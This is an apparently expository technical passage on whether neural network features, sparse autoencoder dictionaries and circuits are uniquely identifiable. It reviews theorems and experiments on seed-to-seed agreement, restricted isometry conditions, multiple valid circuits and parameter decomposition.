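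One argument for expecting similar features in different networks is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that people usually train larger networks for harder tasks, and the extra width may restore the freedom that the task removes. Their analysis doesn't cover changes that span several hidden layers, so deeper networks may have even more freedom.

### Agreement on the data alone

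So far, the networks have agreed on every possible input. Agreement on the data alone allows further changes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, which is never negative. The units max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) then behave like linear units, and we can replace

a₁·max(0, x₁) + a₂·max(0, x₂)

with

a₁·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + (a₂ − a₁)·max(0, x₂).

Both networks give the same output for every picture, but the first unit responds to one pixel in one network and to the sum of both pixels in the other. The outputs would differ at the input (−1, 2), which isn't a picture.

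Correlations in the data have a related effect. As Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, a unit with no connection to a pixel may recover its brightness from other pixels that vary with it. If two pixels are always equal, a unit that reads one and a unit that reads the other have the same values on all the data. The units represent the same feature on that data, but would represent different features if the pixels differed.

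### When later layers preserve distances

In the linear examples, the second layer undoes our changes to the first. If the later layers can stretch or shrink distances only slightly, they cannot undo much, so the hidden layers of equivalent networks should be similar. Nelson and colleagues make this precise in Theorem 1.

Split a network at the hidden layer into an encoder f, which computes the hidden vector, and a decoder g, which computes the output from it. If two networks have the same outputs, then

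g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)),

and the map g′⁻¹(g(h)) converts the first network's hidden vectors into the second's. Suppose each decoder changes small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. The combined map then changes them by at most (1 + L)², which is 1 + 2L + L². When L is small, such a map must be close to a rigid motion (a rotation or reflection with a shift), as in their theorem on structural recovery. The two hidden layers therefore agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most

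c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is now the diameter of the hidden layer, the largest distance between two hidden vectors.

The constant c is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three, and it does not decrease as the number of dimensions grows.

| L | √(2L + L²) | Error bound in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 diameters |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 diameters |
| 1 | 1.73 | 33 diameters |

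None of these bounds is informative. If two hidden layers have the same diameter, we can shift one so that a single pair of matching vectors coincides, and every other pair is then at most two diameters apart. In three dimensions, the theorem's bound improves on this only when L is below about 0.006, and L would have to be about 0.00001 to guarantee an error of a tenth of the diameter. The theorem explains why the ambiguity might be close to a rotation, but gives no useful guarantee for networks of realistic size.

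It also assumes that the decoder is smooth, that different hidden vectors always give different outputs, and that the hidden vectors fill a convex region. The second assumption rules out units that the output ignores, like the one added to max(0, x).

Nelson and colleagues apply the theorem to the earlier layers of language models, but this seems to need a further assumption. Two models that make the same predictions can have final representations that differ by an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions much more than others. The map between the two models' earlier layers would then include that stretching and might not be close to rigid. One way to avoid the problem is to treat the log probabilities as the output and assume that the whole path from the hidden layer to them nearly preserves distances.

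### A test on handwritten digits

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted trend with autoencoders that compress each MNIST digit to two numbers. They used linear layers that preserve distances, so only the activation function could distort them. This function multiplied negative values by a constant α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the network is linear and the decoder causes no distortion, while at α = 0 the activation function is a ReLU.

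They trained ten pairs of autoencoders for each of six values of α, using different random starting weights. After excluding 11 pairs that fitted poorly, they found the rigid motion that best matched the two latent spaces in each pair. The remaining error shrank as the measured distortion of the decoders approached zero. Separate autoencoders for each digit showed the same pattern.

This supports the trend but not the numerical bound. With three layers in the decoder, the limit on stretching is 1/α³, which is already 1.37 at α = 0.9, far above the range where the bound is informative. The linear end of the trend is expected, because a linear autoencoder with a distance-preserving decoder performs principal component analysis, so its two latent coordinates should agree up to a rotation or reflection.

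### How closely trained models agree

The same team compared pairs of larger models that other researchers had trained. Pythia-160M is a small language model, the masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing parts of their inputs, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. For each pair, the researchers tried four ways to match one model's representation to the other's:

- matching individual units one to one, allowing for changes of sign,
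- the best rigid motion, with one overall change of scale,
- the best linear map, and
- ICA in each model, followed by one-to-one matching.

The table shows the average distance that remained between matching representations, as a fraction of the diameter.

| Pair of models | Units one to one | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
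| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

In every pair of models, the representations as a whole agree better than their individual units do. The result of a linear probe is therefore more likely to carry over from one model to another than a name given to a single unit.

Only the masked autoencoders test Theorem 1 here, because their decoders are nonlinear. The Pythia and ResNet representations come from the last layer before the output, where the older result about linear maps applies. In both pairs of autoencoders, a general linear map removes more than half of the error left by a rigid motion, so the representations do not differ mainly by a rigid motion. For Pythia, the theory allows any invertible linear map, but the best one is only slightly better than a rigid motion. The theorems therefore do not predict the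 pattern very well.

The errors are also hard to judge in absolute terms, because typical distances between representations may be much smaller than the diameter. An error of 0.131 could therefore be a large disagreement. The researchers fitted the maps on the models' training data and did not test them on new data, which probably favours the linear map because it is the most flexible.

### How ICA reduces the rotation

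Finding the best rigid motion between two models' representations requires both models, but independent component analysis (ICA) can be applied to each model separately and still makes the representations more similar. If the representations agree up to a linear map, they differ only by a rotation or reflection after whitening. ICA then finds the least Gaussian axes of each representation, which differ by the same rotation or reflection. Expressing each representation in its own axes therefore removes this difference, except for the order and signs of the axes.

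Nelson and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if the models agree only up to a linear map and an error of ε, the error after ICA is at most Kε + K′ε². The constants depend on how much better the best axes score than nearby ones in the ICA search. For two uniform sources, excess kurtosis changes a lot with direction, so a small disagreement between the models hardly moves the best axes. If excess kurtosis varied only between −0.02 and −0.01, the same disagreement could move them far.

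The theorem requires the representation to have a clear best set of axes, but not to consist of independent variables. This requirement for clear axes may partly explain why ICA helped more with the masked autoencoders than with Pythia, where the ICA axes were only slightly more consistent between runs than the original units.

### Giving units fixed roles

Ordinary training cannot assign a feature to a particular unit. The usual random starting weights treat all the units in a layer alike, and so does gradient descent, so the order of the features varies from run to run. Some researchers have designed architectures that break this symmetry by fixing part of each weight matrix in advance. Bürgin and colleagues study layers with the weights

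F + D ⊙ W,

where training changes only W. The matrices F and D are part of the architecture and stay the same in every run, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An entry of 0 in D stops training from changing that weight, and if the matching entry of F is also 0, it removes the connection.

Making the units formally different is not enough to give them stable roles, because they may still be interchangeable on the data. Bürgin and colleagues therefore ask how large a unit's trainable weights must be for it to compute a given feature. Adapting one of their examples, suppose that each input has the form

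(s, 0.1s, t, 0.1t),

and that unit 1 sees only the first and last numbers while unit 2 sees only the middle two. Either unit can compute s or t. But unit 1 needs a weight of 1 for s and 10 for t, and for unit 2 it is the other way round. Assigning s to unit 1 and t to unit 2 costs 2 in squared weights, and the opposite assignment costs 200. Training that favours small weights should therefore choose the first assignment in every run. If the inputs were (s, s, t, t), both assignments would cost 2, and removing the connections would have no effect on the units' roles.

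An experiment on artificial data showed the same effect. Each input contained two signals, copied to between 1 and 10 positions, and each unit had a 15 per cent chance of being connected to any given position. Averaging the weights of two trained networks combines each unit with the one in the same place in the other network, so it tests whether the units have matching roles. With one copy of each signal, many units could receive only one signal or neither, and the averaged network worked. With ten copies, a unit had an 80 per cent chance of receiving at least one copy of a given signal, and the averaged network performed badly.

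Large fixed weights are more effective than missing connections at making separately trained networks learn corresponding units in the same positions. Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the correlations between units in different runs. When the fixed weights were large enough, matching units by position was almost as good as the best possible matching. When the fixed weights were zero, which is the same as removing those connections, averaging the weights of two networks without first reordering their units worked badly.

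The data still matter when F is large. With 64 hidden units and artificial data that varied in only 2 dimensions, averaging two networks reduced accuracy by 46.4 percentage points. With 32 dimensions, the reduction was 6.1 points. In two dimensions, some of the 64 units are bound to have fixed weights with nearly the same effect on the data, and these units can swap roles with little effect on performance.

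Averaging two ordinary networks usually fails, but in the same experiments it worked reasonably well on both image datasets once the researchers had reordered the units of one network to match the other. Separate runs therefore seem to learn broadly similar units in different orders, at least in these small image models. The result doesn't show that each unit has an exact counterpart, because averaging can tolerate some mismatch.

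Fixed weights also have drawbacks. When they are much larger than the trainable weights, the hidden units remain close to the random features they started with. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate certain functions well. The fixed weights are also random, so the units' roles are consistent only among people who use the same ones. Another laboratory could draw different fixed weights and always find the same feature in a different unit from the one the first laboratory found.

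## Whether one trained network has a unique set of features

After training, a researcher can read every weight of a network and compute every activation. The ambiguities about latent variables and weights no longer matter for that network, but it is still unclear how to divide it into parts. The same activation vector can be written as a sum of feature directions in many ways, and several subsets of the network's units may each account for the same behaviour. If two decompositions meet every criterion equally well, the claim that the network has a feature for legal citations may be true under only one of them.

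### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

Let h be an activation vector with N entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a code z with K entries and reconstructs h from it:

z = σ(W(h − b)), ĥ = Dz + b

Training chooses W, D and b to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖². The K columns of D form the dictionary, and each column, or atom, is a candidate feature. There are usually many more atoms than units, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest entries. Older SAEs use ReLU and add an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. A small SAE for a language model might have 768 units, 4,096 atoms and 40 nonzero entries per code.

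Statisticians have long studied the similar problem of dictionary learning, in which both D and the sparse codes are unknown. Even when D is known, finding the best code generally requires a search over combinations of atoms. An SAE replaces this search with one multiplication by W, followed by σ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) explains that this makes SAEs fast enough for billions of tokens, but that such a simple encoder may miss the best code.

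Sparsity can make a code unique even when there are more atoms than dimensions. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the vector (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two atoms and about 1.41 times the third. If a code may have only one nonzero entry, it must use the third atom, but if it may have two, both codes are valid. In general, codes with at most k nonzero entries are unique if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The difference between two such codes for the same vector has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary D maps it to zero, so linear independence forces it to be zero.

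In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call this the spark condition. They adapt an older theorem under which the dictionary is also unique, up to the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem requires exact reconstruction of vectors generated from a special set of codes. The number of codes in this set is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k atoms from K, which has 195 digits when K = 4,096 and k = 40. Fewer vectors may be enough, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem therefore shows that a large dictionary can be unique, but not that any trained SAE's dictionary is.

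### Agreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two SAEs trained on the same network learn the same features. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one, once by their decoder vectors (the columns of D) and once by their encoder vectors (the rows of W), each time choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity. An atom counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

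By this definition the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their atoms. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of atoms with no counterpart in any other SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, it was still about 35 per cent for a typical SAE.

Some of the unshared atoms are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the network has no feature for such citations.

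Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a list of the features the model actually uses. They attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training loss. If that is the whole explanation, the best dictionary might still be unique, and better training would find it. They also find that longer training increases the overlap between seeds, which is consistent with this but does not show that the overlap would ever approach 100 per cent.

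### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely report how well separately trained SAEs agree, because otherwise researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch and cannot replicate each other's findings. They also argue that a circuit is hard to check if its features change between runs, in reply to people who think the field should study circuits and higher-level concepts instead of individual features.

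Their measure is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, it reached 0.80. They also asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of matched atoms were. The average rating was 8.3 for sampled pairs with a cosine above 0.58 (83 per cent of all pairs) and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. The most frequently active atoms had an average cosine of 0.96 between runs, and the rarest had 0.51. A rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of dangerous request, is therefore less likely to reappear in a second SAE.

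The two papers disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and Song and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different layers and dictionary sizes, and they scored agreement differently. An average of 0.80 can include many pairs that would fail a test requiring at least 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder. Song and colleagues also chose the most consistent settings for each kind of SAE, so their figures show what careful tuning can achieve.

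In their experiments on artificial data with 80 true features, the atoms of a 160-atom SAE matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the match to the true features was 0.75 and the match between runs was 0.60. When an SAE has more atoms than there are true features, each run can represent a true feature in several acceptable ways, so low agreement between runs does not always mean that the SAE missed the true features. Nor does high agreement show that it found them, because statistical identifiability does not imply structural identifiability.

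The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the features met a strict test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features that another SAE would also find. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of the two SAEs converge as data increase, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique.

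A result by Gerasimov and colleagues may explain part of the instability. The features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction, and groups of them span the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. This resembles factor analysis, where the data determine a subspace but not the axes within it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several and reporting their stability across seeds.

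### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Suppose that every run did produce the same dictionary. Two SAEs could still use different atoms for the same activation vector. Nelson and colleagues show this with a dictionary that contains two pairs of atoms in the same plane. For example, let the atoms be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

Then

(1, 1) = d₁ + d₂ = 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄,

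up to rounding. Both codes have two nonzero entries and reconstruct the vector equally well, but they have no atoms in common. A researcher with one SAE would report that features 1 and 2 are present, and a researcher with the other would report features 3 and 4.

Their Theorem 3.2 generalizes this example. It states that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that produces k-sparse codes and uses the problematic atoms has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well with different atoms. The dictionary in their proof is extreme, because all its atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions. With k = 40 and 768 units, such a dictionary would leave out 728 dimensions of the activations. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but not that trained SAEs have dictionaries like this.

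### The restricted isometry condition

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues use a condition from the theory of signal recovery, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. The dictionary then almost preserves the lengths of sparse codes, which means that any small set of atoms is nearly orthogonal.

A short calculation shows why this helps when two SAEs share a dictionary. Suppose that z and z′ both reconstruct h to within a distance e. Then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2e apart, and if the condition holds for the difference z − z′,

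‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2e/√(1 − δ).

If reconstruction is perfect and δ is below 1, the codes must be equal. In the four-atom example, the two codes differ by (1, 1, −0.75, −0.75), which D maps to zero, so no δ below 1 satisfies the condition.

Checking the condition for every combination of atoms is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the atoms active in either of two independently drawn codes. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. Their guarantee therefore covers only the distribution of activations on which they check the condition.

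Their Theorem 3.6 concerns two SAEs that satisfy this condition and reconstruct almost every activation vector with a squared error of at most ε. It makes two further assumptions about the codes:

- The atoms occur in varied combinations. In particular, for every atom there must be pairs of codes that have only that atom in common, and no two atoms may always occur together.
- For each combination of k atoms that occurs, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region of k dimensions.

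The dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs then agree up to order, sign and a bounded error, which goes to zero as ε does.

The case k = 2 explains the assumptions geometrically. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, and varying their coefficients spreads the data over part of it. If d₁ occurs with d₂ in some inputs and with d₃ in others, the data lie on two planes that cross along the line through d₁. A second SAE that reconstructs the data well must reproduce both planes. Because it satisfies the same assumptions, its atoms must also lie where planes cross, so it must include d₁ or −d₁. If d₁ and d₂ always occurred together, the data would lie in a single plane and would not determine the directions of the atoms within it.

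The published proof originally relied on a weaker assumption about the coefficients. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues tried to formalize the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. They found that the original assumption would have to hold for each pair of SAEs jointly, and replaced it with the one above.

### Tests of the more stable designs

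Nelson and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three modified versions. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative and one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second, iSAE, adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry condition. The third, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

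They trained each version several times with different seeds and matched the atoms between runs. The code overlap in the table is the number of atoms active in both runs' codes for an input, divided by the number active in at least one. The last column converts this overlap to the approximate number of shared atoms, out of the 40 active in each code. The artificial data come from a known random dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

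| Data | Version | Reconstruction error | Cosine between dictionaries | Code overlap | Common atoms, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 8 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 26 |
| Artificial | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 26 |
| Artificial | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 40 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
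| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |

iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable on the artificial data, but the test favours it because the researchers generated codes with both positive and negative coefficients, which TopK can represent only with a second atom for each direction. The encoder matters. AbsTopK's dictionaries agreed well but its codes did not, and when the researchers replaced its encoder with a standard algorithm that searches for a good code, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

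On Pythia-160M, the version with the lowest reconstruction error has the least stable dictionaries and codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, though they also think the SAEs might be too small. The theorem does not predict high stability here anyway. The activation vectors have length 1, so an error of 0.148 leaves 15 per cent of the squared length unexplained. Even with δ = 0, the calculation above would then allow two codes to differ by 0.77, which is nearly the length of a code.

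Nelson and colleagues' measurements of the isometry condition also do not establish that δ is below 1. They take the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an input and compute the eigenvalues of their matrix of dot products, which would all be 1 if the atoms were orthogonal. They then report the average squared deviation from 1. The penalty reduced this average from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia-160M. But a single eigenvalue of zero would be enough to allow two codes for the same vector, and it would add only about 0.013 to the average.

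AbsTopK gave the most stable codes on Pythia-160M, which the theory does not fully explain. When the researchers replaced its encoder with the search algorithm, the overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.398, whereas on artificial data it rose. The two encoders seem to agree on codes that the dictionaries alone would not single out. The isometry penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 under the search but lowered it for the SAE's own encoder. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised the overlap for the encoder too, from 0.524 to 0.585.

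These differences in stability hardly affect some practical tests. When the researchers used a few atoms to detect known concepts in Pythia-160M, all four versions had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909. Detection only requires that some atoms carry the information, which is true of many decompositions. Removing a misleading cue by setting atoms to zero depends more on the particular atoms, and scores ranged from 0.293 for iSAE-ME to 0.381 for TopK. The most stable version, AbsTopK, was not the best at either task.

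### When an SAE recovers true features

Agreement between runs would matter more if theory also showed that the shared features are the true ones. In 2025 two groups published theorems on this question that appear to reach opposite conclusions. Both assume that true features exist and that an activation vector is a sum of a few of them with non-negative strengths. Nobody can check this assumption directly in a language model.

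The negative result comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has the direction (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0, −1). If their strengths are 0.5, 1 and 0.8, the activation vector is

h = 0.5(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) + 0.8(0, −1) = (0.5, 0.2).

An SAE that has learned exactly these three directions gives the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature shrinks from 1 to 0.2, the third drops to 0, and the first now looks strongest. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE generally fails in this way unless the true features are so sparse that hardly any two are active together. In that limit, the SAE recovers the features exactly, and if it has as many atoms as there are true features, the solution is unique up to order.

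The example is less damaging to SAEs than it may seem, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation vector. No method could recover the original strengths from h alone, and neither could a later layer of the network. If the goal is to explain what the network can use, the SAE's answer is arguably better. Cui and colleagues propose improving recovery by giving less weight in the loss to dimensions where many features interfere.

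Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a particular training algorithm recovers all the true features when the data come from their model and meet certain conditions. The algorithm adjusts each unit's bias to control how often the unit is active. Biases help when features overlap slightly. For example, if two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, an input containing only the first at strength 1 gives the second unit a value of 0.1, and a bias of −0.2 turns that unit off.

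The theorems do not contradict each other, because Cui and colleagues leave out biases and study the best solutions of the usual loss, whereas Chen and colleagues include biases and study the solution that one algorithm reaches. Chen and colleagues also report that a practical version of their method gave more consistent features than the alternatives on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is evidence that their method gives repeatable features, but it does not show that the language model satisfies the assumptions of their proof.

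### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers also explain a network by finding a circuit and describing the algorithm it carries out. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that is enough to produce some behaviour. A complete explanation must give both the algorithm and its location in the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate in a large class.

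Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tested two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits and then for logic gates that fit the values of the circuits' units. In the second, they started with an algorithm made of logic gates and looked for places where the network might carry it out.

A simpler invented network shows how ambiguity arises. For inputs a and b, let

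u = max(0, a − b), v = max(0, b − a), output = u + v.

The unit u is 1 only for the input (1, 0), and v is 1 only for (0, 1), so u and v are never both 1. The gates "u or v" and "exactly one of u and v" differ only when both units are 1, so the output unit could compute either.

An intervention can distinguish them. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0) and replace v with the value it takes for (0, 1). Then u and v are both 1 and the output is 2. If we read any output of at least 1 as true, this supports "or". The second strategy uses many such replacements. An algorithm is perfectly aligned with the network if, for every replacement, changing the matching value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output.

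Even this stricter test did not give a unique answer in the XOR network.

| Question | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | The circuit alone gives the correct output for every test input | 85 circuits |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | The logic gates fit the values of the units | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Is there only one algorithm? | Replacements have the same effect in the algorithm and the network | Both of the two algorithms tested |
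| Does an algorithm have only one location? | The same | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

The 85 circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total. These counts don't reliably measure how much the explanations disagree. The search did not exclude circuits that contain a smaller perfect circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do nothing. But it covered only gates that correspond to single units, so it missed any interpretation that spreads a gate over several units.

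As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfectly aligned locations from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one aligned location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that spare capacity causes much of the ambiguity.

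Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so they searched only the last few layers, which were three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

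Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique if it predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. This argument works only for uses on which the valid explanations agree, as in the task-based test for latent variables. In the invented network, the two gates make the same prediction for every input but different predictions when someone forces both units on. Anyone who relies on prediction and control therefore has to state which inputs and interventions are relevant.

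Stricter criteria are another option. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a completely different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including a causal reason for leaving out each excluded part, and they also suggest testing explanations against several criteria at once. It is not known whether either approach would leave exactly one explanation.

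A third reply is that different circuits may be versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The researchers prepared four sets of prompts with words of different frequency and a fifth with a natural mixture. They ran an automatic circuit search three times on each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

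The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. The different connections do not by themselves show that the models have a separate mechanism for rare words. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency also improved performance at the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the frequency sets achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal values between rare-word and common-word prompts also left the computation intact.

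The same tests did find separate mechanisms in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules, so the tests can detect a difference. They may still miss very small effects, and they would not detect separate mechanisms for different positions in the text or for different features within a component. The study shows that many circuits share a working core, which reduces the ambiguity about where the computation happens, but it does not show that the core has only one interpretation.

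When testing a circuit, some studies keep every outgoing connection of each unit or component in it, instead of only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It therefore makes circuits look more complete than they are and hides the differences between them.

A single circuit may also combine several mechanisms, so the opposite mistake is to read it as one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

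| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both tasks, although each separate circuit fails on the other's task. Almost all of the mixed-prompt circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it appears to combine two mechanisms rather than use a more general one, which could also score highly.

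Rai and colleagues found signs of the same problem within single tasks. They made several versions of each task, for example by changing the grammar or the number of people in a sentence, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. They counted a transfer as a failure whenever the drop in score exceeded the noise in the measurement, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. On one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

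Two different circuits can therefore be the same mechanism, and a single circuit can contain more than one mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs gives better evidence of whether they are the same mechanism than comparing their connections does.

### Decomposing the weights

SAEs split up activations, and most circuit searches select from the units or components a network already has. A newer approach splits up the weights themselves. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method writes the whole list of a network's weights as a sum of components,

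θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each component may involve several layers. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be needed rarely, so that only a few of them are enough to reproduce the output for any one input. The method estimates from gradients which components an input needs.

This took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a version that needs less computation. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. A small network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same, while a penalty keeps the total importance low.

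Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights is not enough to make them unique. For example, a layer that copies its two inputs has the identity as its weight matrix. One decomposition has a piece for each input. Another has a piece that copies the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a piece that copies (−0.71, 0.71). Both add up to the identity.

| Input | Pieces needed, first decomposition | Pieces needed, second decomposition |
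|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If most of the data resemble the first two rows, the penalty selects the first decomposition. If most of the data are multiples of (1, 1) or (−1, 1), it selects the second. If both inputs are nearly always active in varying proportions, as in the last row, the decompositions tie. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on the data as well as the network.

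Randomly weakening the pieces removes another ambiguity. Adding a useless piece C along with −C leaves the sum unchanged, but weakening the two by different amounts would change the output for any input they act on. The method would have to count both as important for those inputs, which gives a higher loss than leaving them out.

Neither paper proves that its decomposition is unique. The example suggests that a proof would need assumptions like those of Theorem 3.6: each input uses few pieces, the pieces occur in varied combinations, and no small set of pieces can replace another. The evidence so far comes mainly from small networks whose intended mechanisms the researchers knew in advance. Nobody knows the mechanisms of a language model in advance, but repeating the decomposition with different seeds and text samples would at least show which pieces reappear.
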